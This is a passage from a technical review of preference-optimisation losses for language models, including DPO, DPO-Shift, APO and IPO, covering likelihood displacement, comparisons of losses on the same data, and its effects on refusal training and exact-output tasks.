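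The second choice hardly lets the preferred response rise, because it can gain at most the probability that the rejected response gives up. For the pair with log-probabilities of −50 and −52, that is 0.13 nats. The logarithmic version allows any gain, provided that the rejected response loses the same number of nats, and it also did better in the paper's tests. In training, the researchers replace the strict constraint with a penalty:

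$$\mathcal L_{\text{C2-DPO}}=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[(\rho_w+\rho_l)^2\big]$$

The guarantee no longer holds with the penalty, because the penalty is zero at the start. In the two-gradient example, the preferred response's log-probability therefore falls at first, as it does under DPO. With $\beta=0.1$ and the paper's $\lambda$ of 0.0002, it drops by about 2.3 nats before the penalty reverses the fall. The loss also limits displacement. At these settings, the mean log-probability of the preferred responses cannot drop by more than about 17 nats while the loss stays below its starting value.

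Asadi and colleagues compared the method with DPO on Zephyr-7B and OLMo-13B models trained on UltraFeedback, and on GPT-J trained on TL;DR. It beat DPO on MT-Bench for both UltraFeedback models. On TL;DR, it improved on the baseline at higher sampling temperatures, where the model's choice of words is more random. They observed that raising the preferred response's probability does not always give the best model. The best results usually came when some responses outside the data gained probability, and a constraint on the two responses in a pair does not control whether that happens.

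### DPO-Shift: a smaller weight on the rejected response

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's reward by a number $k$ slightly below 1:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO-Shift}}=-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w-k\,\rho_l)\big)\Big]$$

Yang and colleagues prove that, compared with one step of DPO, this changes the preferred response's log-probability by an amount proportional to $(1-k)\,g_w\cdot g_l$. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the log-probability therefore ends up higher than under DPO. The change in the margin is proportional to $(1-k)\,(g_w\cdot g_l-\lVert g_l\rVert^2)$, which is usually negative. On UltraFeedback's test set, using a Llama 3-8B model after SFT, they found that the first quantity was positive for 71.4% of the pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%.

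The two-gradient example shows the exchange. The rates leave out the slope of the loss.

| k | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.60 | −2.40 | +1.80 |
| 0.95 | −0.52 | −2.20 | +1.68 |
| 0.75 | −0.20 | −1.40 | +1.20 |
| 0.50 | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.60 |

The preferred response's probability rises only if $k$ is below 0.625, and for those values the margin grows less than half as fast as under DPO. This agrees with the experiments, in which small values of $k$ raised the probability of preferred responses but lowered reward accuracy. Yang and colleagues recommend values close to 1.

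They report a visible shift in the preferred responses' log-probabilities even at 0.99, with almost no change in reward accuracy, although the table suggests that even 0.95 should make little difference. At 0.95, the perplexity on UltraFeedback's held-out preferred responses was 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the difference is about 1.4 nats per token, or nearly 290 nats over a 200-token response.

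The effect is probably so large because $k$ acts on the overall level of the two log-ratios, which DPO leaves free. With $k$ below 1, the loss rises if both log-ratios fall by the same amount. This pressure is weak, but little counteracts it over a whole run. With $k$ above 1, the loss would fall instead, and could keep falling indefinitely as both responses became less likely. When Yang and colleagues tried $k = 1.05$, the model soon produced unreadable text.

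The perplexities compare DPO-Shift with DPO, not with the model before training, so they do not show whether DPO-Shift prevented displacement or only reduced it. The loss still allows displacement because, as with DPO, it can approach zero however much the preferred response's probability falls, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by sufficiently more. The table applies the losses to runs A and B, again with $\beta=0.1$.

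| Loss | Start | Run A | Run B | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 | no limit |
| Chi-squared PO | 0.693 | 0.127 | almost 0 | no limit |
| SquaredPO | 0.693 | almost 0 | almost 0 | no limit |
| C2-DPO, λ = 0.0002 | 0.693 | 0.447 | 0.127 | 17 nats |
| DPO-Shift, k = 0.95 | 0.693 | 0.146 | 0.133 | no limit |

The gains in answer quality were modest. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings, some with a constant $k$ and others where $k$ rose or fell during training, and scored the models on MT-Bench.

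| Setting | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, k = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, k = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, k = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, k rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Seven of the 16 settings beat DPO on Llama and three beat it on Qwen, but only two beat it on both. With so many settings and one score for each, some of these wins may be due to chance. DPO-Shift did better in a direct comparison with DPO, where a judge model was given a reference answer and assessed both models' answers partly by how close they were to it. That criterion favours DPO-Shift, which is designed to keep such answers likely.

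### Bounded DPO: a limit on what the rejected response can contribute

DPO-Shift reduces the rejected response's influence by a constant factor, so a large enough fall in that response's probability can still outweigh any fall in the preferred response's probability. Bounded DPO, from *Rethinking DPO* (2025), makes the loss less sensitive to the rejected response and guarantees a lower bound on the preferred response's probability.

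Limiting how much the rejected response adds to the margin can protect the preferred response. Suppose a fall in the rejected response's probability could add at most 5 nats to the margin. If the preferred response's log-probability then fell by more than 5 nats, the margin would be negative and the loss would be higher than at the start.

*Rethinking DPO* also criticises DPOP and DPO with an SFT term, and reports that Bounded DPO beat the methods it was compared with across several datasets and model sizes. The paper's theory covers one preference pair per prompt, and the researchers lacked the computing power to test a broader range of models and losses.

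## Comparisons of several losses on the same model and data

Most of the measurements so far compare one new loss with DPO, usually at settings chosen by the people who proposed the new loss. Training the same starting model on the same pairs with many different losses is more informative. Two studies from 2024 did this and also tracked log-probabilities. One is about which losses raise the log-probability of the preferred response, and the other is about whether it should rise at all.

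### A common condition for ten losses

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, wrote ten losses in one general form:

$$\mathcal L=-\Big[m\big(h_w(\log\pi_w)-h_l(\log\pi_l)\big)+\Lambda(\log\pi_w)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The functions $h_w$ and $h_l$ score the two responses, $m$ turns the difference between the scores into a loss, and $\Lambda$ is an extra term such as an SFT term. In DPO, $h_w$ and $h_l$ both multiply by $\beta$ and $\Lambda$ is zero. In KTO and SPPO, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are different functions. The paper calls the family margin-based, although KTO and SPPO score each response separately.

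Any loss of this form moves the parameters along $a_w g_w-a_l g_l$, as in the analysis of KTO above, with

$$a_w=m'\,h_w'+\Lambda',\qquad a_l=m'\,h_l'$$

For one pair and small steps, when both weights are positive, the two responses move in the intended directions if

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{preferred rises:}\quad & g_w\cdot g_l<\frac{a_w}{a_l}\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2\\
\text{rejected falls:}\quad & g_w\cdot g_l<\frac{a_l}{a_w}\,\lVert g_l\rVert^2
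\end{aligned}
$$

Raising the ratio $a_w/a_l$ makes it easier for the preferred response's probability to rise but harder for the rejected response's probability to fall. In the two-gradient example, the preferred response's probability rises if the ratio is above 1.6, and the rejected response's falls if the ratio is below 2.5. The change in each probability depends on the other response's gradient, which Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call "gradient entanglement".

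The ratio $a_w/a_l$ is 1 for DPO and for R-DPO, a variant with a length penalty inside the comparison. For SimPO it is the length of the rejected response divided by that of the preferred one. Adding an SFT term increases $a_w$ and does not change $a_l$. For KTO the paper gives a ratio proportional to $\lambda_D/\lambda_U$ and draws no general conclusion. That expression omits the distance of each response from $z_0$, which also changes KTO's ratio during training.

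The paper's result for SPPO is doubtful. The paper derives a ratio above 1 by using the log-probability where SPPO's loss uses the log-ratio. With log-probabilities of −50 and −52 and a target of 1,000, the paper's formula gives about 1.11. With log-ratios, which are zero at the start of training, the formula gives exactly 1, so SPPO starts in the same direction as DPO.

### Nine losses on TL;DR

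The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for one epoch, with LoRA, no SFT stage and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for every loss. They tracked log-probabilities on held-out pairs and described results for nine losses, not including KTO. RRHF applies a hinge loss to per-token average log-probabilities and adds an SFT term. SLiC-HF is SLiC with an SFT term.

| Loss | What supports the preferred response | Coefficient | Preferred response |
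|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | nothing | β = 0.1 | fell |
| R-DPO | nothing | α = 0.2 | fell |
| IPO, averaged over tokens | nothing | not listed | fell, per token |
| SimPO | nothing | γ = 0.5 | fell, per token |
| SPPO | its own target | not listed | rose |
| CPO | SFT term | λ = 1 | rose |
| RRHF | SFT term | λ = 1 | rose |
| SLiC-HF | SFT term | λ = 1 | rose |
| DPOP | penalty below the reference | λ_P = 50 | rose |

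The preferred response's probability fell under every loss that depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, and rose under every loss that separately supports the preferred response. This is good evidence that the difference between the two kinds of loss matters, because the data, starting models and learning rate were the same throughout. The effect also appeared on pairs outside the training set.

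The comparison is less informative about how strong the SFT term needs to be, because the coefficients were large. An SFT term this strong can also make the rejected response more likely, as the CPO example showed, and in one of the paper's published plots both responses become more likely towards the end of training. This would matter in safety training, where the main aim may be to make the rejected response less likely.

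SPPO raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one, which is better than expected from its starting ratio. Its separate targets for the two responses are a likelier explanation than the paper's ratio, because they raise the preferred response's probability again if it falls at first.

To satisfy both conditions at once, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues propose scaling the two gradients to equal length before subtracting them, but they do not test this. The ratio is then $\lVert g_l\rVert/\lVert g_w\rVert$, which is 2 in the two-gradient example. Up to a common factor, the preferred response gains at a rate of 0.2 and the rejected one loses at 0.4. Training would also require more computation, because each pair needs two separate gradients.

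### Tokens that both responses share

The same paper also asks what makes the two gradients similar. In a simplified model, the responses differ in one token and are otherwise identical. The tokens before the difference contribute nothing, since their updates cancel. At the difference itself, the preferred token gains at a rate of $1-p_w+p_l$, as in the linear model in the section on DPO, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the two competing tokens. (The main text prints the last two signs the other way round, but the appendix has them right.)

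The preferred response can become less likely because of the shared tokens after the difference. In this model, these tokens are assumed to be more predictable after the preferred token than after the rejected one, and both responses use the same adjustable logits at each position. Suppose a shared token has a probability of 0.9 in the preferred response and 0.7 in the rejected one, with a single alternative token having the remaining probability in each case. Its log-probability in the preferred response then changes at a rate of −0.04. If $p_w$ is 0.5 and $p_l$ is 0.3, the log-probability of the preferred token rises at a rate of 0.8, so 20 such shared tokens cancel that increase, and more than 20 reduce the log-probability of the whole preferred response.

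The researchers tested this on GPT-2 small, which they trained to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were only "Positive." and "Negative.", DPO raised the probability of the preferred response. This probability fell when the label was followed by "sentiment", and fell further when it was followed by "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of identical tokens pointed in similar, sometimes almost the same, directions, whereas the gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions.

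However, in both cases where the preferred response's likelihood fell, the measured gradients still satisfied the condition for it to rise. The single-pair condition can therefore miss displacement even in a small, controlled experiment. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues suggest that their approximation, which assumes very small steps, was too loose. Interactions between pairs could also explain the mismatch.

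Shared tokens do not fully explain the falls in likelihood, since Razin and colleagues also saw large falls with one-token answers. The sentiment task keeps the wording almost constant, so it isolates an effect that other differences between responses may outweigh in ordinary data.

### APO and the case for letting the preferred response fall

The preferred response in a pair may be worse than what the model already writes. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, give the example of a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, trained on pairs of responses that score 8 and 6. Making the response that scores 8 more likely could make the model worse. In UltraFeedback, models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred responses.

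They therefore propose two losses, one for each situation. With $r_w=\beta\rho_w$ and $r_l=\beta\rho_l$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L_{\text{APO-zero}}&=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l)\\
\mathcal L_{\text{APO-down}}&=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)
\end{aligned}
$$

APO-zero is for preferred responses that are better than the model's own. It rewards raising the likelihood of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one. APO-down is for preferred responses that are worse than the model's own. It rewards lowering the likelihood of the preferred response while widening the margin between it and the rejected one.

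At $\beta=0.1$, APO-zero and APO-down both start at zero. APO-zero falls to −0.22 in run A and −0.46 in run B, so it favours run B, in which the preferred response gains likelihood. APO-down falls to −0.61 in run A and −0.15 in run B, so it favours run A, which shows displacement.

Apart from a constant, APO-zero is the same as KTO on pairs with $z_0$ fixed at zero and both lambdas at 1, so in the two-gradient example it starts with the same temporary fall in the preferred response. APO-down's two pushes on the preferred response cancel at the start, so at first it affects that response only indirectly, through its push against the rejected one. In the example, that push lowers the preferred response at a rate of 0.04, slightly faster than DPO does.

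### Four sources of preference pairs

The researchers made four datasets of 29,000 to 32,000 pairs each from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In their own method, CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), the rejected response is an answer by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the preferred response is GPT-4-turbo's revision of that answer, which improves it with as few changes as possible. In one pair, the revision corrects the number of Parisian restaurants in a table from two to three and keeps most of the surrounding text.

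In the on-policy dataset, Llama wrote both responses and GPT-4-turbo chose between them. The off-policy dataset uses the existing UltraFeedback responses. In Stronger Preferred, GPT-4-turbo wrote an answer from scratch, and the researchers always labelled it as preferred to Llama's. On average, the two responses in a CLAIR pair share 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 24% in Stronger Preferred.

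They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with each of five losses, for 18 epochs at $\beta=0.1$ and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷. After every epoch they tested the model on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before training, the model scored 41.5 on the June 2024 version and 40.5 on the August version. The table shows the mean change from these scores over the 18 checkpoints, in points, with June first.

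| Data, and how the preferred responses compare with the model's | DPO | KTO on pairs | SFT | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy, mostly worse | −0.7 / 2.9 | −2.9 / 1.2 | −1.6 / 0.4 | −2.0 / 1.3 | 0.6 / 3.5 |
| On-policy, slightly better | 0.6 / 2.7 | −0.5 / 1.1 | −0.9 / 2.6 | 0.0 / 2.2 | 1.6 / 3.1 |
| CLAIR, better | −1.7 / 2.8 | 0.8 / 2.9 | −0.9 / 0.9 | 2.9 / 4.4 | −5.2 / −3.6 |
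| Stronger Preferred, better | −6.9 / −4.4 | −5.2 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 2.7 | −2.7 / −12.0 | −12.5 / 0.2 |

The off-policy and CLAIR results support the claim that the preferred response's likelihood should rise only if that response is better than the model's own answers. APO-down did best on the off-policy data and worst on CLAIR, where APO-zero did best. On CLAIR, APO-zero scored about 8 points higher than APO-down on both versions of the test, which is too large a gap to explain by luck on a few questions.

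The on-policy results are less clear. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues count this dataset as a success for APO-zero because its best checkpoint gained more than APO-down's (4.7 against 3.7 points on the June version, 5.4 against 4.3 on the August version). But APO-down had the higher average across checkpoints on both versions. Perhaps neither direction is clearly right when the preferred responses are only slightly better than the model's average.

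The results on the Stronger Preferred dataset suggest that the claim doesn't always hold. GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred responses, so APO-zero should have helped, but it made the model worse on both versions. SFT on the same preferred responses improved the model slightly, so the damage seems to come from the contrast with the rejected responses. The researchers' explanation is that the preferred and rejected responses differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and a contrastive loss trains the model on all of these differences.

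The results of the two APO losses on this dataset are also almost reversed between June and August. The model's answers grew by about 10,000 characters under APO-down and by 243 under APO-zero, which suggests that APO-down was the run that broke down. The August figures for the two losses may therefore have been swapped by mistake.

The researchers plotted log-probabilities for DPO and the APO losses, but not for KTO, on 100 held-out pairs from each of the four datasets. On all four, APO-zero gave the preferred responses their highest rewards and APO-down their lowest. DPO followed APO-zero at first and then fell towards APO-down. The curves for CLAIR and Stronger Preferred looked very similar even though the test scores differed, so a developer could not have identified the harmful dataset from the likelihood curves alone.

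### Head-to-head studies from 2025 and 2026

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study with likelihood curves for DPO, IPO and KTO together, but two studies from 2026 compare the scores of all three. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with 20 variants of DPO, using five random seeds for each, and tested them on GSM8K. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) compared several losses for updating a model's factual knowledge, using the same data, learning rate and seed. SamPO and the paper's own method scored higher than DPO, IPO and KTO.

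| Loss | GSM8K, mean and standard deviation | Factual updates, best score | Factual updates, final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.8 ± 2.3 | 56.0 | 54.6 |
| IPO | 52.4 ± 0.8 | 55.7 | 46.0 |
| KTO | 50.5 ± 2.1 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| ORPO | 53.9 ± 0.6 | – | – |
| SPPO | 52.6 ± 1.5 | – | – |
| APO | 48.1 ± 2.7 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2 ± 2.1 | – | – |

On GSM8K, only SimPO differed from DPO by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of comparisons, and it scored worse. ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO was not significant, nor was any gain for IPO or KTO. For 12 of the 20 losses, all five seeds ended at exactly the same training loss, so changing the seed probably did not change the training. Most published comparisons use one run per loss, and many of the differences they report are smaller than ORPO's lead.

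The next table sets out the design of the main comparisons.

| Study | Losses | Model and data | Tuning | Measure | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan, Zeng and colleagues | DPO, R-DPO, IPO, SimPO, SPPO, CPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF, DPOP | Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, TL;DR | one learning rate for all, one epoch | log-probabilities on held-out pairs | fell under the first four, rose under the other five |
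| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | DPO, KTO, SFT, APO-zero, APO-down | Llama-3-8B, four datasets from the same prompts | one learning rate and β, 18 epochs | MixEval-Hard, plus log-probabilities for three losses | highest under APO-zero, lowest under APO-down, DPO first high and then low |
| *Style-Debiased DPO* | DPO, IPO, KTO, SamPO, own method | synthetic pairs about facts | one learning rate, one seed | best and final score | no curves found |
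| *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* | 20 variants, including DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO | 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | five seeds | accuracy | no curves found |

### Why rankings of the losses are unreliable

The same coefficient can mean very different things in different losses. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues and *Style-Debiased DPO* both used the TRL library's version of IPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens, so the target of $1/(2\beta)$ applies to each token. At $\beta=0.1$, two 40-token responses would have to move 200 nats apart to reach it, compared with 5 nats in the original loss. A target that distant hardly limits training, so results for this version are weak evidence on whether the original IPO limits displacement.

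Loss values can mislead in the same way. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* calls Cal-DPO's training pathological because its final loss was between 10 and 45. But at $\beta=0.1$, Cal-DPO's loss starts at about 50.7, so if the study used that value, the loss fell during training. Cal-DPO's accuracy of 52.2% was also higher than DPO's, which is further evidence against a failed run.

Some losses have more coefficients to tune than others. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that in its comparison on Anthropic-HH, KTO and SimPO each had one extra coefficient. Tuning the extra coefficients separately gives those losses more chances to do well, but leaving the coefficients at their default values may handicap the losses.

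Training every loss at the same learning rate favours the losses that suit that rate. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained KTO at 2 × 10⁻⁷, but its developers recommend a rate 25 times higher, 5 × 10⁻⁶. This may partly explain KTO's poor results on the off-policy data. Using a different rate for each loss also causes problems, as in Razin and colleagues' single-token experiment.

How the examples are grouped can also matter. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also split each pair into two examples and trained with KTO and an unpaired version of APO-zero. The unpaired version has the same terms as the paired one, but its mean change on CLAIR in June was −1.5 points, compared with +2.9 for the paired version. KTO had done worse than APO-zero on pairs but did 3 points better on the split examples. If the batch size stayed at 16 examples, splitting the pairs doubled the number of updates, which could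 explain at least part of the change.

The source of the pairs can nearly reverse the ranking of losses. On the off-policy data, the order by mean June score, from highest to lowest, was APO-down, DPO, SFT, APO-zero, KTO. On CLAIR it was APO-zero, KTO, SFT, DPO, APO-down. KTO's advantage over DPO on the maths and code data in the Eurus comparison therefore may not carry over to pairs whose preferred responses are worse than the model's own.

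Even with unlimited comparisons, the choice of which responses to compare affects what a model learns from a given loss. Chen and colleagues prove this for IPO. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. If all three are sampled equally often, B has the highest average win rate because it always beats C. At $\tau=0.1$ and with a uniform reference model, IPO then makes B about twice as likely as A. If A and B each make up 45% of the samples instead, the same raters and loss make A about 1.6 times as likely as B.

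A loss that looks safe after one round on fixed pairs may behave differently after several rounds on pairs generated by the current model, since Chen and colleagues found a risk of collapse in such loops. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* argues for generating new pairs because fixed data may leave out many good responses, which better models can supply in later rounds.

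The ranking also depends on when training stops. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, IPO's best score was within 0.4 points of DPO's, but by the end of the run it was 8.7 points behind. SimPO may need to stop early for a different reason, which is that it has no reference model. *Explicit Preference Optimization* says that training it to convergence is never feasible. For DPO, the stopping point can even determine whether the preferred response has become more or less likely. In the APO experiments, DPO's rewards for the preferred response followed those of APO-zero at first and fell only later.

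## Whether avoiding displacement gives a better or safer model

Displacement is a problem only if it makes the model's answers worse, which cannot be determined from the log-probabilities of the preferred responses. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained two models to refuse unsafe requests, and displacement made the models comply with them far more often. For general chat, however, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the models that gave the preferred responses the highest likelihood did not write the best answers. The two results are compatible because the harm depends on which responses gain the probability that the preferred ones lose.

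### Refusal training that made models comply

Razin and colleagues took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and trained on 85% of them, or about 370. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If a pair contained one of each, the refusal was the preferred response. If the labels matched, a reward model was used to select the preferred response.

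Gemma and Llama already refused most of the requests before training, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. After one epoch of DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the 370 training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on the held-out prompts were similar.

Safety training often involves a compromise with helpfulness, but here the only aim was refusal. Results were similar when the researchers broke ties at random instead of using the reward model, which could have favoured refusals that were closer to helping. Refusal rates dropped both when they trained only on pairs with two refusals and when they trained only on pairs with two non-refusals.

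The drop might have been smaller with a lower learning rate. The researchers tried five rates and chose the largest at which the loss was lower after one epoch than at the start. This was 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the DPO default mentioned in the section on KTO.

### Three remedies under DPO and IPO

The researchers then tried three ways to prevent the drop:

- adding an SFT term to the loss
- keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, that is, the least similar responses
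- replacing the models' own responses with human-labelled ones from SORRY-Bench, so that every pair contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal

They repeated the experiment with IPO. The table shows how many nats of log-probability the preferred responses gained or lost on average.

| Training | DPO, Gemma | DPO, Llama | IPO, Gemma | IPO, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | −73.4 | −65.9 |
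| All pairs, with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | +10.1 | +20.3 |
| Human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | +27.4 | +26.2 |
| Filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | −45.9 | −29.2 |

The models became safer with filtering, even though their preferred responses lost 28 to 46 nats, the worst result of any remedy in this table under both losses. Under DPO, filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, and under IPO it also mitigated the drop in refusal rates.

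The type of pair probably explains this. Low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal. Training on them makes compliance less likely, so the probability that the refusal loses can go to other refusals, in which case the displacement is benign. When both responses are refusals, training makes one of them less likely, and the model can end up complying.

Filtering also shortened the training. Five per cent of 370 pairs is about 18, which is one update per epoch at a batch size of 32, compared with 12 for the full dataset. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept, which longer training could also explain. Length does not seem to be the whole explanation, though. Refusal rates also dropped in the run on pairs with two non-refusals, which had fewer than about 110 pairs and so at most four updates per epoch.

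The test of the SFT term was fair, because the researchers chose its coefficient for the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. For DPO they used 1 for Gemma and 0.1 for Llama. For IPO, whose loss is much larger, they used 1,000 for both. If the term sums over tokens, as in their analysis, these values are 2 to 20 times the initial slope of the preference loss. At such a ratio, both responses in the two-gradient example become more likely. The model then mostly learns to imitate refusals it wrote itself, which may be why the gain was small.

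A test of a remedy for displacement should include harmless requests as well as unsafe prompts, because a model that refused everything would have a 100% refusal rate on the unsafe ones.

### A study in which middling likelihood did best

Shi and colleagues trained 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R model using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss with a term that supports the preferred response. For each loss, they tried six values of the main coefficient. They trained on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of more than 100,000 pairs, then used a reward model to compare each trained model's answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. The win probability was $\sigma(r-r')$, where $r$ and $r'$ are the rewards of the two answers.

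The models with the highest win probability often had a likelihood of the preferred responses in the middle of the range, so a higher likelihood did not always help. A quadratic curve fitted the relationship between likelihood and win probability better than a straight line, with a root-mean-square error 24.42% lower for the 7B model and 25.78% lower for the 35B model. A quadratic can never fit worse than a line on the same data, but these improvements are large, equivalent to removing 43% and 45% of the line's squared error.

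The margin did not predict model quality any better than preferred likelihood did. Under DPO and IPO, runs with very large margins often got worse after about 1,000 steps. Answer length does not explain the pattern either, because its correlation with preferred likelihood was weak and not statistically significant (−0.11 for the 7B model and 0.20 for the 35B model).

Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit of a slightly lower likelihood to greater diversity. Models that gave the preferred responses less probability used a wider range of word sequences across their answers. Win probability rose with diversity up to a point, but the most diverse models did worse.

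However, these are correlations across runs and checkpoints. A smaller $\beta$ lets DPO move the model further, which changes more than the preferred likelihood, so a middling likelihood may only mean that the model has had a suitable amount of training. The study also compares likelihoods with one another and not with their starting values, so a middling likelihood does not correspond to a particular amount of displacement.

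The experiments with an SFT term come closer to testing the effect of likelihood itself. The researchers combined three values of $\beta$ with four SFT coefficients. Where the term had little effect on the likelihood of the preferred responses, the win probability also barely changed. They concluded that the term can regulate likelihood, keeping it from falling too low, but can also push it too high.

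### When the fall has gone too far

The same study identifies two warning signs that developers can monitor during training. One is a reversal in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them.

Suppose the model has only two plausible next tokens and the preferred response contains the first. That token starts with a probability of 0.8, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. As displacement lowers the probability to 0.5, the entropy rises to its maximum of 1 bit and the model's answers become more varied. If the probability falls further, to 0.1, the entropy drops to 0.47 bits because the other token is now much more likely. For DPO and IPO, the entropy often began to fall at the same point as the win probability.

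The hinge-loss models showed the other sign, a fall in the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens relative to the rest of the vocabulary, even though their entropy kept rising. Answers then become more random, and the model may mix languages. Developers can track both signs from the model's next-token probabilities, without a judge. Shi and colleagues suggest using them to decide when to stop training or to adjust the strength of the SFT term.

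### Where the lost probability has to go

A small calculation shows why the same fall can be harmless in one task and harmful in another. Suppose the preferred response loses probability $\delta_w$ and the rejected one loses $\delta_l$, and a share $s$ of the total goes to other acceptable responses. If the rejected response is unacceptable, the chance of an acceptable answer changes by

$$s\,(\delta_w+\delta_l)-\delta_w$$

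The table applies this to two prompts. In both, the preferred response falls from 0.60 to 0.20 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.01. The freed probability of 0.49 goes to the other responses in proportion to their starting probabilities.

| | Many good answers, before | After | One right answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Rejected | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
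| Other acceptable answers | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Other unacceptable answers | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Chance of an acceptable answer | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Displacement hardly matters when a prompt has many good answers, such as a request to describe a house for sale. It matters more when a question has only one right answer, because any probability that answer loses goes to wrong answers.

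The calculation has to change for the refusal experiment, where displacement was catastrophic even though there are many ways to refuse. In most of those pairs the rejected response was also acceptable, so the change is $-(1-s)(\delta_w+\delta_l)$, which is never positive. The model therefore refuses less often unless all the lost probability goes to other refusals.

For responses of ordinary length, these probabilities have to refer to groups of similar responses. A single response with a probability of 10⁻²² will practically never appear, so making it even less likely doesn't affect users. A drop in its probability matters only as a sign that similar responses have also become less likely, which isn't always true. In the experiment by Pang and colleagues, DPO lowered the likelihood of the preferred maths solutions but still raised GSM8K accuracy, although by much less than DPO with an SFT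 term did.

Shi and colleagues also found that, within the same set of models, the relationship between likelihood and performance depended on the task. On two sets of factual questions, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, scores rose with the likelihood of the preferred responses, and GPT-4o's judgements showed the same trend. On open-ended prompts, where many answers are good, models with mid-range likelihoods did best.

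### Tasks that require an exact output

*PVminerLLM2* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested several losses on data extraction, where almost any deviation from the correct output is an error. The models were trained to read messages from patients and list what each message expresses, with a category (the code), a subcategory and the supporting words. The preferred response was the correct list, and the rejected one was the same list with a label swapped, an entry missing or an entry added, so the two were nearly identical. These are the F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) for the codes with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

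| Training | Code F1 |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 76.97 |
| IPO | 54.48 |
| Cal-DPO | 66.80 |
| DPO | 70.24 |
| DPOP | 72.43 |
| New method | 81.40 |

All four existing losses made the model worse than SFT alone. DPOP, which penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability, did the least damage. But Cal-DPO also tries to keep that probability up and scored below DPO, so this is not enough to prevent the damage. The log-probabilities would be needed to tell how much of each drop in accuracy came from displacement.

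The new method adds an SFT loss only for tokens of the preferred response whose probability is below a threshold. It also gives more weight to the labels, the tokens that differ between the two responses, and rare categories. Fodeh and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and report that the SFT loss on unlikely tokens mattered most.

Scores on the supporting words were much less sensitive than scores on the codes. DPOP scored 4.5 points below SFT on the codes but matched it on the supporting words, where an answer also counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the reference. This fits the calculation above, since more than one answer is acceptable. The swapped-label pairs may also have contributed, because both responses in each pair quote the same words.

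The new method's advantage over SFT shrank with model size, from 4.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.6 at 8 billion and 0.6 at 70 billion. The 0.6-point gain is about as large as the variation between SFT runs with different seeds. Larger models started from higher scores and had less room to improve. The researchers compared the existing losses only on the smallest model, so the damage seen there may not occur in larger ones.

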